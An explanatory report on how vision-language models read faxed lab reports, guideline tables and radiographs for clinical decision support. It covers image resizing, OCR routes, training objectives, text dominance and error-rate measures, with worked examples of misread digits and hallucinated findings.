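# Combining clinical text with document and medical images in language-model decision support, and the errors that images introduce

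## Clinical evidence in words and in images

Clinicians use evidence in words, such as a patient's history or a nurse's note, and in images, such as an X-ray. A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. A doctor or patient can give one of them a chest X-ray or a photo of a lab report and type a question about what to do next.

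Much of a patient's record exists only as images of pages, which text-only software misses. But images also introduce errors. A model can misread a smudged digit or describe a shadow that isn't on the film, and its wrong answer will be as fluent as a right one. How often these errors occur and how easy they are to notice depend a good deal on the type of image.

### Record documents, published evidence and patient images

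Record documents, such as faxed letters, lab reports and handwritten forms, each concern one patient. They contain mainly text, but a scanner or fax machine turns that text into an image, in which a 5 is only a pattern of dark dots. *MedRepBench* (2025), a test of how well models interpret medical reports, describes pages that reach a model as phone photographs, PDF files or screenshots, some with folds, missing edges or bad lighting. Such pages also have no standard layout.

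Published evidence, which includes guideline pages, dosing tables, flowcharts and the graphs in research papers, is not about a particular patient. The print is usually clean, but the layout is difficult because a dose can't be interpreted without its row and column headings, or a flowchart box without the arrows that lead to it. Pages from patient records and pages from guidelines are both document images, meaning scans, faxes, photographs or rendered pages whose content is mainly text, tables, forms or figures.

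Patient images show the patient's body or its signals. They include radiographs, skin photographs and electrocardiogram (ECG) tracings of the heart's electrical activity. They contain little text to copy out. Someone has to interpret them, and trained people sometimes disagree.

This difference affects who can catch a model's errors. Any clerk holding the fax can see that a model has given 3.9 where the page has 5.9, but only someone who can read a chest film can tell that a model has described fluid in a clear chest. Patients at home usually can't read one.

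Some pages are part text and part image. In the Mini-Cog, a short screening test for cognitive impairment, the patient draws a clock face, and the drawing is scanned into the record. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to read such drawings from a Texas health system. The model's answers differed from the human readers' answers 130 times on the clock pages. In 81 of those cases, the drawing was ambiguous. For instance, two hands of equal length pointing at 12 and 4 can mean 12:20 or 4:00.

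### What the software does and who uses it

Many papers call these models "multimodal LLMs" (large language models). In *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this name contradicts itself, because a large language model by definition learns from text alone. They prefer "vision-language model". Such a model takes in a picture as image tokens, numerical units that it processes alongside the words.

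Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient case-specific information or advice relevant to diagnosis or treatment. It long predates language models. ONC's *The Basics*, an introduction from the US government's office for health information technology, lists alerts, reminders, standard sets of orders for a condition and diagnostic support as examples, and includes patients among the users. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, also covers software for patients and caregivers that meets the legal definition of a device.

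A traditional alert relies on structured fields, which each hold one labeled value in an electronic record. A rule can warn a doctor about a potassium of 5.9 if the number is in the potassium field, but not if it appears only in a scanned page. A vision-language model can try to read the scanned page.

Hospitals use language models to answer staff questions and to process records in the background. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, put an assistant inside the record system of a university hospital in Brussels, where it answered questions using patient data, local documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 64% used it daily, mostly to summarize, find information and draft notes. The system in *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale*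 ran without typed questions. It used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert pictured text in colonoscopy reports and letters into machine-readable text. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then extracted the doctor's recommendation on when each patient should return. The system processed the records of 118,181 patients in about nine hours.

Clinicians also consult reference tools that answer typed questions from guidelines and papers. It is hard to tell how many use tools built on language models. Beausejour, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Access to and Exchange of Patient Information Among Physicians*, analyzed a 2024 survey in which 60% of Canadian physicians used some electronic decision support tool, while fewer than 10% used AI technologies. Only about 3% of the physicians invited had replied. The C.D. Howe Institute's *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork*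 reports that 46% of physicians in Canada and 55% in New Zealand used AI in some capacity in 2025, but these figures include administrative work and don't measure use with images.

Patients send images on a large scale. *Citrus-V* (2025), a paper on a medical vision-language model, describes a collection of about 2 million images that Chinese patients had uploaded during routine online consultations. Lab reports were the second most common kind, after photographs of medicine packages. Because the collection was meant to gather documents, the ranking does not show how often patients send pictures of a rash or an X-ray.

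Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judged in June 2026 that vision-language models were not yet widely used in healthcare. They also warned that most early evaluations rely on unvalidated proxies for clinical usefulness and safety.

### How much still arrives as scans and faxes

Clinics still use fax because it works even when their record systems are incompatible. The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where ONC and the American Hospital Association ask acute-care hospitals, among other things, how often they use mail or fax to send or receive summaries of care for patients moving to or from outside institutions.

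| Hospitals using mail or fax for care summaries | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often send | 40% | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Sometimes send | 31% | 34% | 37% | 34% |
| Often receive | 47% | 42% | 35% | 35% |
| Sometimes receive | 29% | 35% | 40% | 46% |

About four in five hospitals received summaries by mail or fax at least sometimes in 2025, slightly more than in 2018. The share that often sent them that way fell until 2023, then returned to its starting level. The survey counts hospitals rather than documents, groups mail with fax, and drew replies from only 54.5% of hospitals in 2025, but it does show that this kind of exchange is still routine.

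Electronic exchange has grown without replacing the fax. According to ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026), 96% of hospitals sent care summaries electronically in 2025 and 93% received them, but only 79% integrated them into their own records. That share has hardly changed since 2022.

Canada has a similar gap between having a digital system and using it to communicate. Statistics Canada's *How digital health tools are giving providers more time to care* (2026) reports that 92% of healthcare providers had access to a digital system in 2024, while 52% used one to send patient information outside their main practice. In the survey that Beausejour and colleagues analyzed, 95% of physicians kept electronic notes and 29% exchanged patient summaries electronically with outside providers. Information that is not sent electronically must be sent another way, though neither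 survey counted faxes.

Tian, Wierts and colleagues (2025), in *A Unique Way to Axe the Fax Through Using Business Automation Workflow*, estimate that 88% of Ontario physicians still fax patient information. In their own project, doctors typed referrals into an electronic platform, software converted each one to a PDF, and a fax service sent it to specialists who had not joined the platform, so the typed data reached them as an image. Between May 2022 and December 2023, 4,504 referrals went out this way. They averaged 5.6 pages, and the longest was 121 pages.

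Fax use in health care varies by country. Weber (2025) reports in *Umstellung von Fax auf neue elektronische Kommunikationsmittel im Gesundheitsbereich* that Austria banned the faxing of sensitive health data from January 1, 2025. Tian and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's National Health Service aimed to stop using fax by April 2020, but one in six of its trusts still used it in 2023. Australian family doctors interviewed for *Digital referral experiences within Australian general practice* kept using fax partly because it confirms receipt, and one compared making a digital referral to sending something into a black hole.

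Michigan Medicine, a university health system, processes about 2,000 faxes a day. Specialist centers may receive a thick file for a single patient, which a nurse or coordinator has to go through before the visit. *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records* warns that staff can miss useful information when they hurry this review.

A ban on fax would also not stop clinics from scanning their own paper records. At the health system where Hsu and colleagues worked, 1,204 patients aged 50 or over had a scanned Mini-Cog in 2025, but only about six of them (0.5%) had the result in a structured field. Among 1,064 children with a documented screening for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 24.6% had the result in a structured field.

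*Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline for extracting patient-level clinical data* reports that researchers rejected 29% of 17,074 scanned forms from Kenyan hospitals for poor quality. Most of the rejected forms were carbon copies of discharge summaries that even people could barely read.

None of these figures measures the share of clinical information that exists only as an image. That share probably varies widely by country and by type of document.

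### Image grounding and how it fails

Image grounding means that an answer depends on what the supplied image shows, so changing the relevant part of the image changes the answer. An image-grounded error is a wrong statement that a model presents as read from an image. The model may misread the image, invent content, or repeat information from the accompanying text as if it came from the image. The term is slightly awkward because in the last two cases the statement has no basis in the image.

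An invented case can illustrate all three. A woman of 70 with heart failure comes to a hospital clinic. Her doctor is considering spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that tends to raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The doctor gives a vision-language model a typed summary of the case and three images:

- a faxed lab report with a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L, which is too high;
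- a guideline page whose dosing table has a starting dose of 25 mg a day for potassium up to 5.0, and "do not start" above that;
- today's chest radiograph, which is clear.

The typed summary mentions a pleural effusion, meaning fluid around the lung, from a month ago.

The first kind of error is misreading, where the model uses the page but gets a number on it wrong. Here, a crease runs through the first digit on the fax, and the model reports 3.9. At 3.9, the advice in the table changes from "do not start" to 25 mg a day, so the error could send the patient home with a drug that endangers her.

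Suppose the doctor then asks what dose the table gives for poor kidney function. The table has no entry for this, but the model answers that the table halves the dose. The model has invented a detail, and the result is commonly called a hallucination, meaning a finding or detail that the model states but the supplied input does not contain. The invention is plausible because many real dosing tables adjust for kidney function. It probably comes from the model's language prior, which is what the model would expect from the words alone.

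Finally, the model's output lists a pleural effusion as a finding on the radiograph, but the effusion comes from the typed summary. This kind of repetition is hard to spot because it agrees with what the doctor already believes, and she may mistake it for independent evidence. If the effusion had still been there, the same sentence would have been true, and nothing in it would have shown that the model had not used the radiograph.

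It is not always possible to tell from a wrong statement what caused it. Suppose the summary had also mentioned a potassium of 3.9 from an earlier visit. The model could then have produced 3.9 by misreading the fax or by copying the old value from the summary. A sharper scan would help with the misreading but do little about the copying.

Hsu and colleagues counted a model's misreadings and inventions on real documents. They reviewed 260 errors that GPT-5.4-mini made on scanned cognitive tests and attributed 34.6% to misread numbers and 13.8% to numbers that did not exist on the page. Of 497 errors on ADHD questionnaires, they attributed 19.5% to misread marks and 17.3% to invention. Many of the rest came from bad scans, corrections and unclear marks. These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, and the reviewers assigned each cause by judgment. The model had no case notes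 beside the form, so the study could not detect copying from notes.

Researchers also use "grounding" to mean the ability to point to where a value appears on the page. Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR+*, tested both reading and pointing on synthetic cancer referral forms. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, extracted the correct value for 95.2% of fields, but gave both the correct value and an accurately placed box around the evidence for only 0.2%. A model can therefore read a page well without being able to show a clinician where to check the values.

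### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and benchmarks

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. In Hsu and colleagues' example, a model that gets 10 of the 12 scores on a page right has an accuracy of 0.833. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with agreed answers, used for comparing models.

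Accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is. If 10 of 100 chest films show an effusion, a model that always answers "no effusion", without using the films, has an accuracy of 90% and a specificity of 100%, but a sensitivity of zero.

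## How a page or picture becomes input to a language model

Before a vision-language model can answer a question about a fax or a radiograph, software must convert the picture into the kind of numbers the model uses for words. The software can compute these numbers directly from the pixels, which is the image route. In the OCR (optical character recognition) route, a separate program extracts the text from the page, and the model gets only that text. Many current products use both routes for PDF files. Each route loses different information, so the errors in an answer can depend on how someone uploaded the page.

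### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image, which is a grid of pixels, must be converted into vectors of the same length. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder. Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Commercial models probably work similarly.

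The first step is resizing. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained further on medical text and images, resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL keeps pictures close to their original size and produces more tokens for larger ones.

Some patient images need conversion before that. A CT scan records a wider range of densities than an ordinary picture file can show. For MedGemma, Google chose three density ranges, one for bone and lung, one for soft tissue and one for the brain, and stored them as the red, green and blue channels of one picture. Densities outside a range appear as black or white in that channel. Claude and OpenAI's models accept only common formats such as JPEG and PNG, so someone has to export a radiograph from the hospital's format. Neither company's models receive the file's metadata, so they don't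 see an examination date that appears only there.

The software then divides the picture into small squares called patches. In Claude, a patch is 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers for a color image.

A vision encoder, a separate neural network, turns the patches into vectors that describe what they show. The encoder also shares information between patches, so the vector for one digit can reflect its neighbors. Many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, which teaches them what a picture is about but may not teach them to read every character in it. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) tested how such models represent pictured words, using synonyms that look different and look-alike words with different meanings. The models told words apart mainly by appearance and clearly separated them by meaning only in the last block of the network. This could matter for look-alike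 drug names such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine, though that extrapolates from the word pairs in the study.

Writing on a patient image also affects the encoder's output. Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, examined breast ultrasound images with typed notes and drawn marks. Every model they compared, especially the non-medical ones, grouped the images partly by these additions.

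The next step, projection, uses a small network to convert the encoder's vectors into ones that the language model can use. This step often reduces their number as well. In Qwen3-VL, the projection network merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 averages four-by-four blocks and produces 256 tokens for any picture, so at 896 by 896 pixels each token covers 56 by 56 pixels.

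The image tokens then join the typed words in a single sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Qwen 2.5 VL models treat them like any other token. In each layer of the language model, a mechanism called attention lets a token collect information from other tokens. For token *i*, the model computes a weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> for each available token *j*, then adds up the information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on image tokens leaves less for words. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token can draw on the picture, the typed case and the answer so far.

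Some recent models have no separate encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model, which has to learn to interpret them itself. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) lists Gemma 4 12B as an example.

### How much detail survives resizing

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. A decimal point one typographic point (1/72 of an inch) wide covers about 4.2 pixels. At full size, the page needs 89 × 126 = 11,214 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. If the software caps the long side at 1,568 pixels, the page shrinks to about 1,108 by 1,568 pixels and needs 2,240 patches, and the decimal point is 1.9 pixels wide.

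Claude limits both the length of an image's long side and the number of tokens it can use. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit determines the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots. It also determines the final size of an A4 page. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the limit as 4,784 tokens per image for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 for earlier ones. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and has several detail settings, and the default keeps an ordinary scan at full size. Google's *Media resolution* sets a number of tokens for each image or PDF page but doesn't state how many pixels a token covers.

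| Model and setting | A4 page after resizing (pixels) | Width of decimal point (pixels) | Patches or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 924 × 1,307 | 1.6 | 1,551 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,623 × 2,296 | 2.7 | 4,756 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,480 × 3,508 | 4.2 | 8,580 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,334 × 1,888 | 2.2 | 2,478 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 362 × 512 | 0.6 | 192 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, image, default | not stated | not stated | 1,120 |
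| Gemini 3 and 4, PDF page, default | at most 2,172 × 3,072 | at most 3.6 | 560 |

The sizes for Claude and GPT-6 Astra come from applying the companies' rules to this page. The calculation for the "high" setting uses the formula in an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, *Images and vision*. The software multiplies the image's width and height by √(32² × patch limit ÷ (width × height)), then trims the result to fit whole patches. The upper bound for Gemini PDF pages comes from Google's *Document understanding*, which describes scaling larger pages down to 3,072 pixels on the long side.

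A higher-resolution scan does not always help. Anthropic gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which is reduced to 924 by 1,307 pixels for the older Claude models. Rescanning the page at 300 dots per inch would give those models an image of the same size.

When software shrinks a page image until a decimal point is smaller than two pixels, the point blends with the white paper around it into a gray smudge, which can merge with a digit or look like a speck of dirt. If the decimal point is lost, a clinician would immediately reject a potassium of 5.9 that became 59, but a dose of 2.5 mg that became 25 mg could pass as real for many drugs.

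A small dot may still be readable, because contrast and the surrounding text help. The arithmetic gives only the amount of detail available, not an error rate. The token counts in the table can't be used to rank the models either, because a token can hold several characters. One patch covers about two digits of 10-point type on the newer Claude models, and three or four digits across and almost two lines of text on the older ones. Google advises that quality on PDFs usually stops improving at 560 tokens a page, and that doubling the number rarely improves text recognition on standard documents, which may not include creased faxes.

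The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google, 2025) found that higher image resolution improved scores even when the number of tokens stayed the same. Google trained small models with image encoders of different resolutions, but always passed on 256 tokens per picture. Scores on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about document images, rose from 31.9 at 256 pixels a side to 45.4 at 448 and 59.8 at 896. For the finished 27-billion-parameter model, cropping large pictures so that the model received them at close to their original size raised the DocVQA score from 85.6 to 90.4 and the score on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, from 59.4 to 76.4.

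Cropping also works for a single lab report. A square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels from the 300-dot-per-inch scan covers about 8.5 cm of paper on each side, and every current Claude model accepts it at full size. The crop still has to include the row and column headings.

MedGemma scales every image to a fixed height of 896 pixels, which leaves a decimal point on the same A4 page only one pixel wide. That size suits a chest radiograph better than a page of small print. Google has since added lab reports and health records to the tasks it trains for (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

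### The OCR route and systems that combine both

With OCR, a specialized program can read the page at full resolution and give the language model typed text, which the model generally handles better than pictures of text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more accurate on text tasks than on equivalent visual tasks. OCR also produces a transcript that a clerk can compare with the page. The colonoscopy system described earlier used OCR.

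An OCR transcript leaves out most of what is not text. A clock drawing is lost, and so may be a circled answer or the arrow between two boxes of a flowchart. Columns can also run together, so that a result appears beside the wrong test. If the OCR program reads a creased 5 as a 3, the language model receives only the 3, with no sign that the digit was doubtful and no page image to check it against.

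The image route keeps the drawing, the circle and the arrow, but not the exact characters. The model has to work out each digit from patch vectors as it writes, and the surrounding words can influence the result. The section on reading scanned records gives measured error rates for both routes.

Language-model systems now commonly give the model both the text of a PDF and an image of each page. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes software that converts every page into an image and provides the page's extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's API does the same, and Google has added the PDF's embedded text to the page images since Gemini 3. In principle, the model can take the characters from the text and the layout from the image.

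Combining the text with the page image helps less with a fax. A PDF made by a word processor contains characters, but one made by a scanner may contain only a picture. Some scanners run OCR and save the result as an invisible layer behind the picture, and any mistake in that layer stays in the file. The model could then receive the same result as 3.9 in the text and 5.9 in the image.

The file type can also change the resolution. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, GPT-5.6 and later models use the "high" setting for PDF pages by default. If that setting has the same limits for PDF pages as for single pictures, a scan loses nearly half its width and height in pixels when a clinic sends it to GPT-6 Astra as a PDF rather than a PNG.

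Some products drop the images altogether under certain conditions:

- The Claude app analyzes images in PDFs of up to 100 pages. From 101 to 1,000 pages it processes only the text, according to Anthropic's help pages. The longest referral in the Ontario fax project, at 121 pages, would be over this limit.
- In ChatGPT Enterprise, the model reads the figures in a PDF that someone attaches to a chat. If the same file sits among a project's stored files, the software retrieves only its text, as OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* explains.
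- OpenAI's programming interface extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files, so a guideline flowchart pasted into a Word document never reaches the model.
- OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, keeps at most eight images from a PDF that it has put through OCR. For a model that accepts only text, it removes them all.

A reader could not tell any of this from a fluent answer about the file. A hospital that tests a model on short PDFs and then uses it on long referral files may rely on a route it did not test.

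### Why training can reward a guess

Developers train these models mainly by next-token prediction. The model receives an image and the beginning of a text, and it has to assign a high probability to the token that comes next. For a text of *T* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>T</sub>, the training program adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | image, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

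The formula includes the image, but a model can reduce much of the loss without using it. In a 20-token sentence about a lab report, for example, the words alone might make 19 tokens predictable, while one digit, the part a doctor needs, depends on the picture. An untrained model might give each of the 19 tokens a probability of 0.3 and the digit 0.1, for a loss of 1.26. If it learns the language and raises the 19 probabilities to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.16. If it then learns to read the digit with a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.05. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from the 19 tokens that don't depend on the picture.

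The training objective still rewards reading the image. In this example, the digit accounts for most of the loss that remains after the model has learned the language. The reward disappears only when the preceding words already determine the answer. If a training report mentions an effusion in its first line, the model is rewarded little for detecting it in the picture when predicting the second line.

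Ge and colleagues measured how much of the loss depends on images. They scored the same texts with the real picture, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain gray picture. The increase in loss from real to gray is the picture's total contribution. The shuffled score divides this increase into global information, such as colors and textures, and layout information, which depends on where things are and includes what the model gets by reading text in the picture.

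In a small model without an encoder, the loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training, which raised the typical probability of the correct token from about 10% to 22%. Replacing the image with a gray picture never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement had come from modeling language. When the same model was given a pretrained encoder, the image mattered far more, making the loss 47% lower than it was without the image.

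The most relevant result for lab reports is accuracy on the digits in answers about documents. The model with the encoder got 90% of these digits right with the picture and 62% without it, so a score of 62% here is not evidence that a model read the document.

These models had at most about a billion parameters and relatively little training. Ge and colleagues also tested finished encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, which drew about ten times as much layout information from documents. The experiment therefore shows that a falling loss is poor evidence of reading, but it does not show that current commercial models fail to read.

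Two theoretical results suggest why this behavior might persist, though neither proves that it does. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss applies only to text tokens. The training signal therefore reaches image tokens only through attention from text tokens, and when that attention is slight, the signal can be close to zero. As a result, training may do little to correct a model that ignores an image patch. The derivation describes a worst case and does not establish how often it occurs.

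*Supplementary Material of Words or Vision* derives an upper limit on a model's error on tasks with images. One term in the limit grows with the share of text-only examples in the training data, which fits the idea that training mostly on text makes a model rely more on text. But a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher actual error, and other terms in the formula shrink as the total amount of data grows.

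### Where text dominance arises inside the model

Researchers have looked for the point in the network where words override the picture, and some measure how much attention goes to each. *When Language Overrules* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by how strongly the attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, favored text tokens over image tokens. On the questions where it favored text most, removing the picture cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. The model was therefore giving relatively little attention to the picture on questions where the picture improved its accuracy. This also makes attention an imperfect measure of use, because removing a picture the model had ignored would not have changed its accuracy.

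Interventions give stronger evidence, because researchers change part of the network and observe the effect on the answer. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tested five models on questions with a false premise, such as one about an object missing from the picture. Some attention heads drove the model toward the false premise and others counteracted it, with a consistent imbalance between the two groups in all five models. The question "How large is the effusion?" has the same kind of false premise when asked about a radiograph that shows no effusion.

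In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found instead that a picture can override what a model knows. They showed five small open models pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. The models usually answered correctly when asked the color of the strawberry in the picture, but often still answered "blue" when asked what color a strawberry usually is. Accuracy on questions about an object's usual color was only 18% to 56%.

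The researchers then switched off selected attention heads, using only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network, carried the stored knowledge. Switching them off changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colors to the color in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture. These models therefore answer from the picture by default, and a small set of mostly late heads has to override that answer with stored knowledge.

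The two findings can both be true. The user supplies the false premise in the text of the question, while the model learned the usual color of a strawberry in training. A strawberry's color is also much easier to see than a faint shadow on a chest film. The language prior may have more influence when the visual signal is weak, but the strawberry experiment did not vary how clear the pictures were.

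The path that visual information takes through the network also depends on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced how this information reached the answer in three open models. It went there directly when the task was to recognize an object, but passed through the text tokens first when the task involved relations between objects. Matching a lab value to its row heading also involves a relation, so one hypothesis is that it takes the longer path, where the wording of the question could more easily interfere.

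Much of the preference for text may not be a bias. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) attributes it largely to the text being stronger evidence in the tests, since a typed sentence is usually clearer than a picture. When the researchers separately blurred images and corrupted passages, the models' preferences shifted with the quality of each. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) likewise found that reliance on text or image changed with the task. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the same pattern, but the researchers could study these two only through their answers, because switching off individual attention heads requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers do not have that access for the commercial models that most clinicians and patients use.

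## Reading scanned records, lab reports and forms

OCR programs and vision-language models can both turn a scanned page into text, but they tend to make different mistakes. A conventional OCR program recognizes characters mainly by shape. When a smudge obscures a character, the program often outputs a string that isn't a word, such as "bisopro1ol" for the heart drug bisoprolol. A vision-language model also uses the words it has already written, so it tends to output a word that fits the sentence.

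*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 typewritten pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The pages aren't medical, but they are noisy scans in pure black and white, like a bad fax. The vision-language models sometimes inserted words that suited the context but weren't on the page. Some also corrected spelling. Despite instructions to keep the original spelling, Qwen 3.6 fixed a misspelled word for "bees", though it left a misspelled "permanent" alone. The OCR program docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, but it misread some words.

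Correcting the spelling of drug names in a medical record could help, because doctors misspell them, but it is dangerous when the nearest familiar name belongs to a different drug.

Some of the vision-language models also skipped large parts of a page or repeated themselves until the output was useless. The repetition often started at a long row of dots, which many paper forms use to mark the space for an answer.

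OCR errors are easy to spot mainly in words, because a wrong letter usually produces a non-word, which a reader or a spell-checker can catch. A misread digit still produces a number, so the error is harder to spot, whichever kind of program made it.

### What an error rate counts

The usual measure of a transcript is the character error rate (CER). It counts the fewest single-character edits that separate the output from a correct transcript:

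CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the correct transcript. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

Suppose a faxed letter of 1,000 characters and 160 words lists bisoprolol 1.25 mg a day, a common starting dose in heart failure. If the transcript has 12.5 mg, the dose is ten times too high, but the character error rate (CER) is only 0.2% because moving the decimal point takes two edits. A transcript with "bisopro1ol 1.2S mg" has the same CER, but a pharmacist would see at once that something was wrong. The word error rate (WER) is even more misleading, because it is lower for the tenfold dose (0.6%, one wrong word) than for the obvious garble (1.3%, two wrong words).

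Scoring rules can completely hide a misplaced decimal point. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, removed punctuation before calculating both rates, which turns both 1.25 and 12.5 into 125. They also scored numbers separately with the punctuation left in, which catches the error.

A single average can mislead as well. In the test by Gardella and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.7% but a mean of 11.2%, because a few very bad pages raised the mean. docTR had a worse median, 5.7%, and a slightly better mean, 10.2%. A clinic choosing between them would need to know what errors each one makes on its worst pages and whether anyone would notice them.

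For forms, researchers often score the extracted fields instead of the full transcript, so the result depends on what counts as a match. *MedDocBench*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests both transcription and extraction on clinical forms in English and Chinese. *MedDocBench Full Dataset* lists 100 images, with 55 documents annotated for transcription and 50 for extraction. The forms in its public sample come mostly from a dental hospital in Hong Kong and include yes/no questions on topics such as penicillin allergy.

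The benchmark's scoring program has an optional setting that matches English and Chinese field names, standardizes values and accepts near matches. Across 12 vision-language models, turning it on changed the weighted scores by 0.13 to 0.46, so two published scores for the same model could differ widely even if its output was identical. The models' transcription scores also didn't reliably predict how well they extracted fields, so a hospital that wants structured data has to test extraction directly.

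### Numbers and units

Neveditsin and colleagues worked with obstetric ultrasound reports from a clinical partner in India, where staff print the reports and photograph them with mobile phones. The photos have blur, shadows and text showing through from the back of the page. The researchers transcribed 60 of them by hand and ran eight systems on the same images. Three of the eight were vision-language models small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware.

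| System | Type | CER | WER | Numbers reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| PaddleOCR | Neural OCR | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% |
| docTR | Neural OCR | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% |
| Surya | Neural OCR | 13.5% | 22.0% | 82.1% |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | Single-model OCR | 10.1% | 39.5% | 83.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | Vision-language model | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% |
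| Phi-4 MM | Vision-language model | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | Vision-language model | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% |

The vision-language models did best on all three measures. Among the OCR systems, PaddleOCR had a lower character error rate than Tesseract but read fewer numbers correctly.

Even Qwen 2.5 VL changed or missed about one number in twenty. Some of these differences would be harmless, since the measure also counts a missing full stop after a number as an error. The model took about 55 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, while Tesseract took 0.6 seconds without one.

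With Tesseract, pages with more wrong characters also tended to have more wrong numbers, so a garbled page was a reason to doubt its numbers. Neveditsin and colleagues found no significant link of this kind for the vision-language models after adjusting for page length and the share of digits. They take this as a sign that the models largely preserve numbers and make their remaining errors elsewhere. It may also mean that an otherwise clean transcript is little evidence that its numbers are correct. However, the models made few errors of any kind on these 60 pages, so the study could easily have missed a weak link.

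The vision-language models occasionally transcribed text from another document visible in the background of the photo. If the document belonged to a different patient, that patient's measurements could end up in the wrong record.

None of these figures counts decimal-point errors separately, but a case from archaeology shows that vision-language models can drop decimal points. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) tested two such models, both specially trained on the task, on records of pottery finds. On a faded scan, both read a height of 1,6 cm, written with a decimal comma, as 16 cm, and one also read 4,3 as 43. Both transcribed a clear scan without errors. Only two images in the collection were this degraded, too few to estimate an error rate.

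A wrong unit can do more damage than a wrong digit. Changing 50 µg to 50 mg takes one substitution and multiplies the dose by a thousand. Overall error rates don't show how often this happens, but *Citrus-V* includes a test on patients' uploaded lab reports that scores units on their own. The scoring program pairs each test in the model's output with the same test on the page, then checks the name, result, unit and reference range separately. The range needs its own score because doctors use it to judge whether a result is high or low. A model could copy a potassium of 5.9 correctly and still call it normal if it misread the upper limit. (This test is also called MedDocBench but has nothing to do with the ICML benchmark.)

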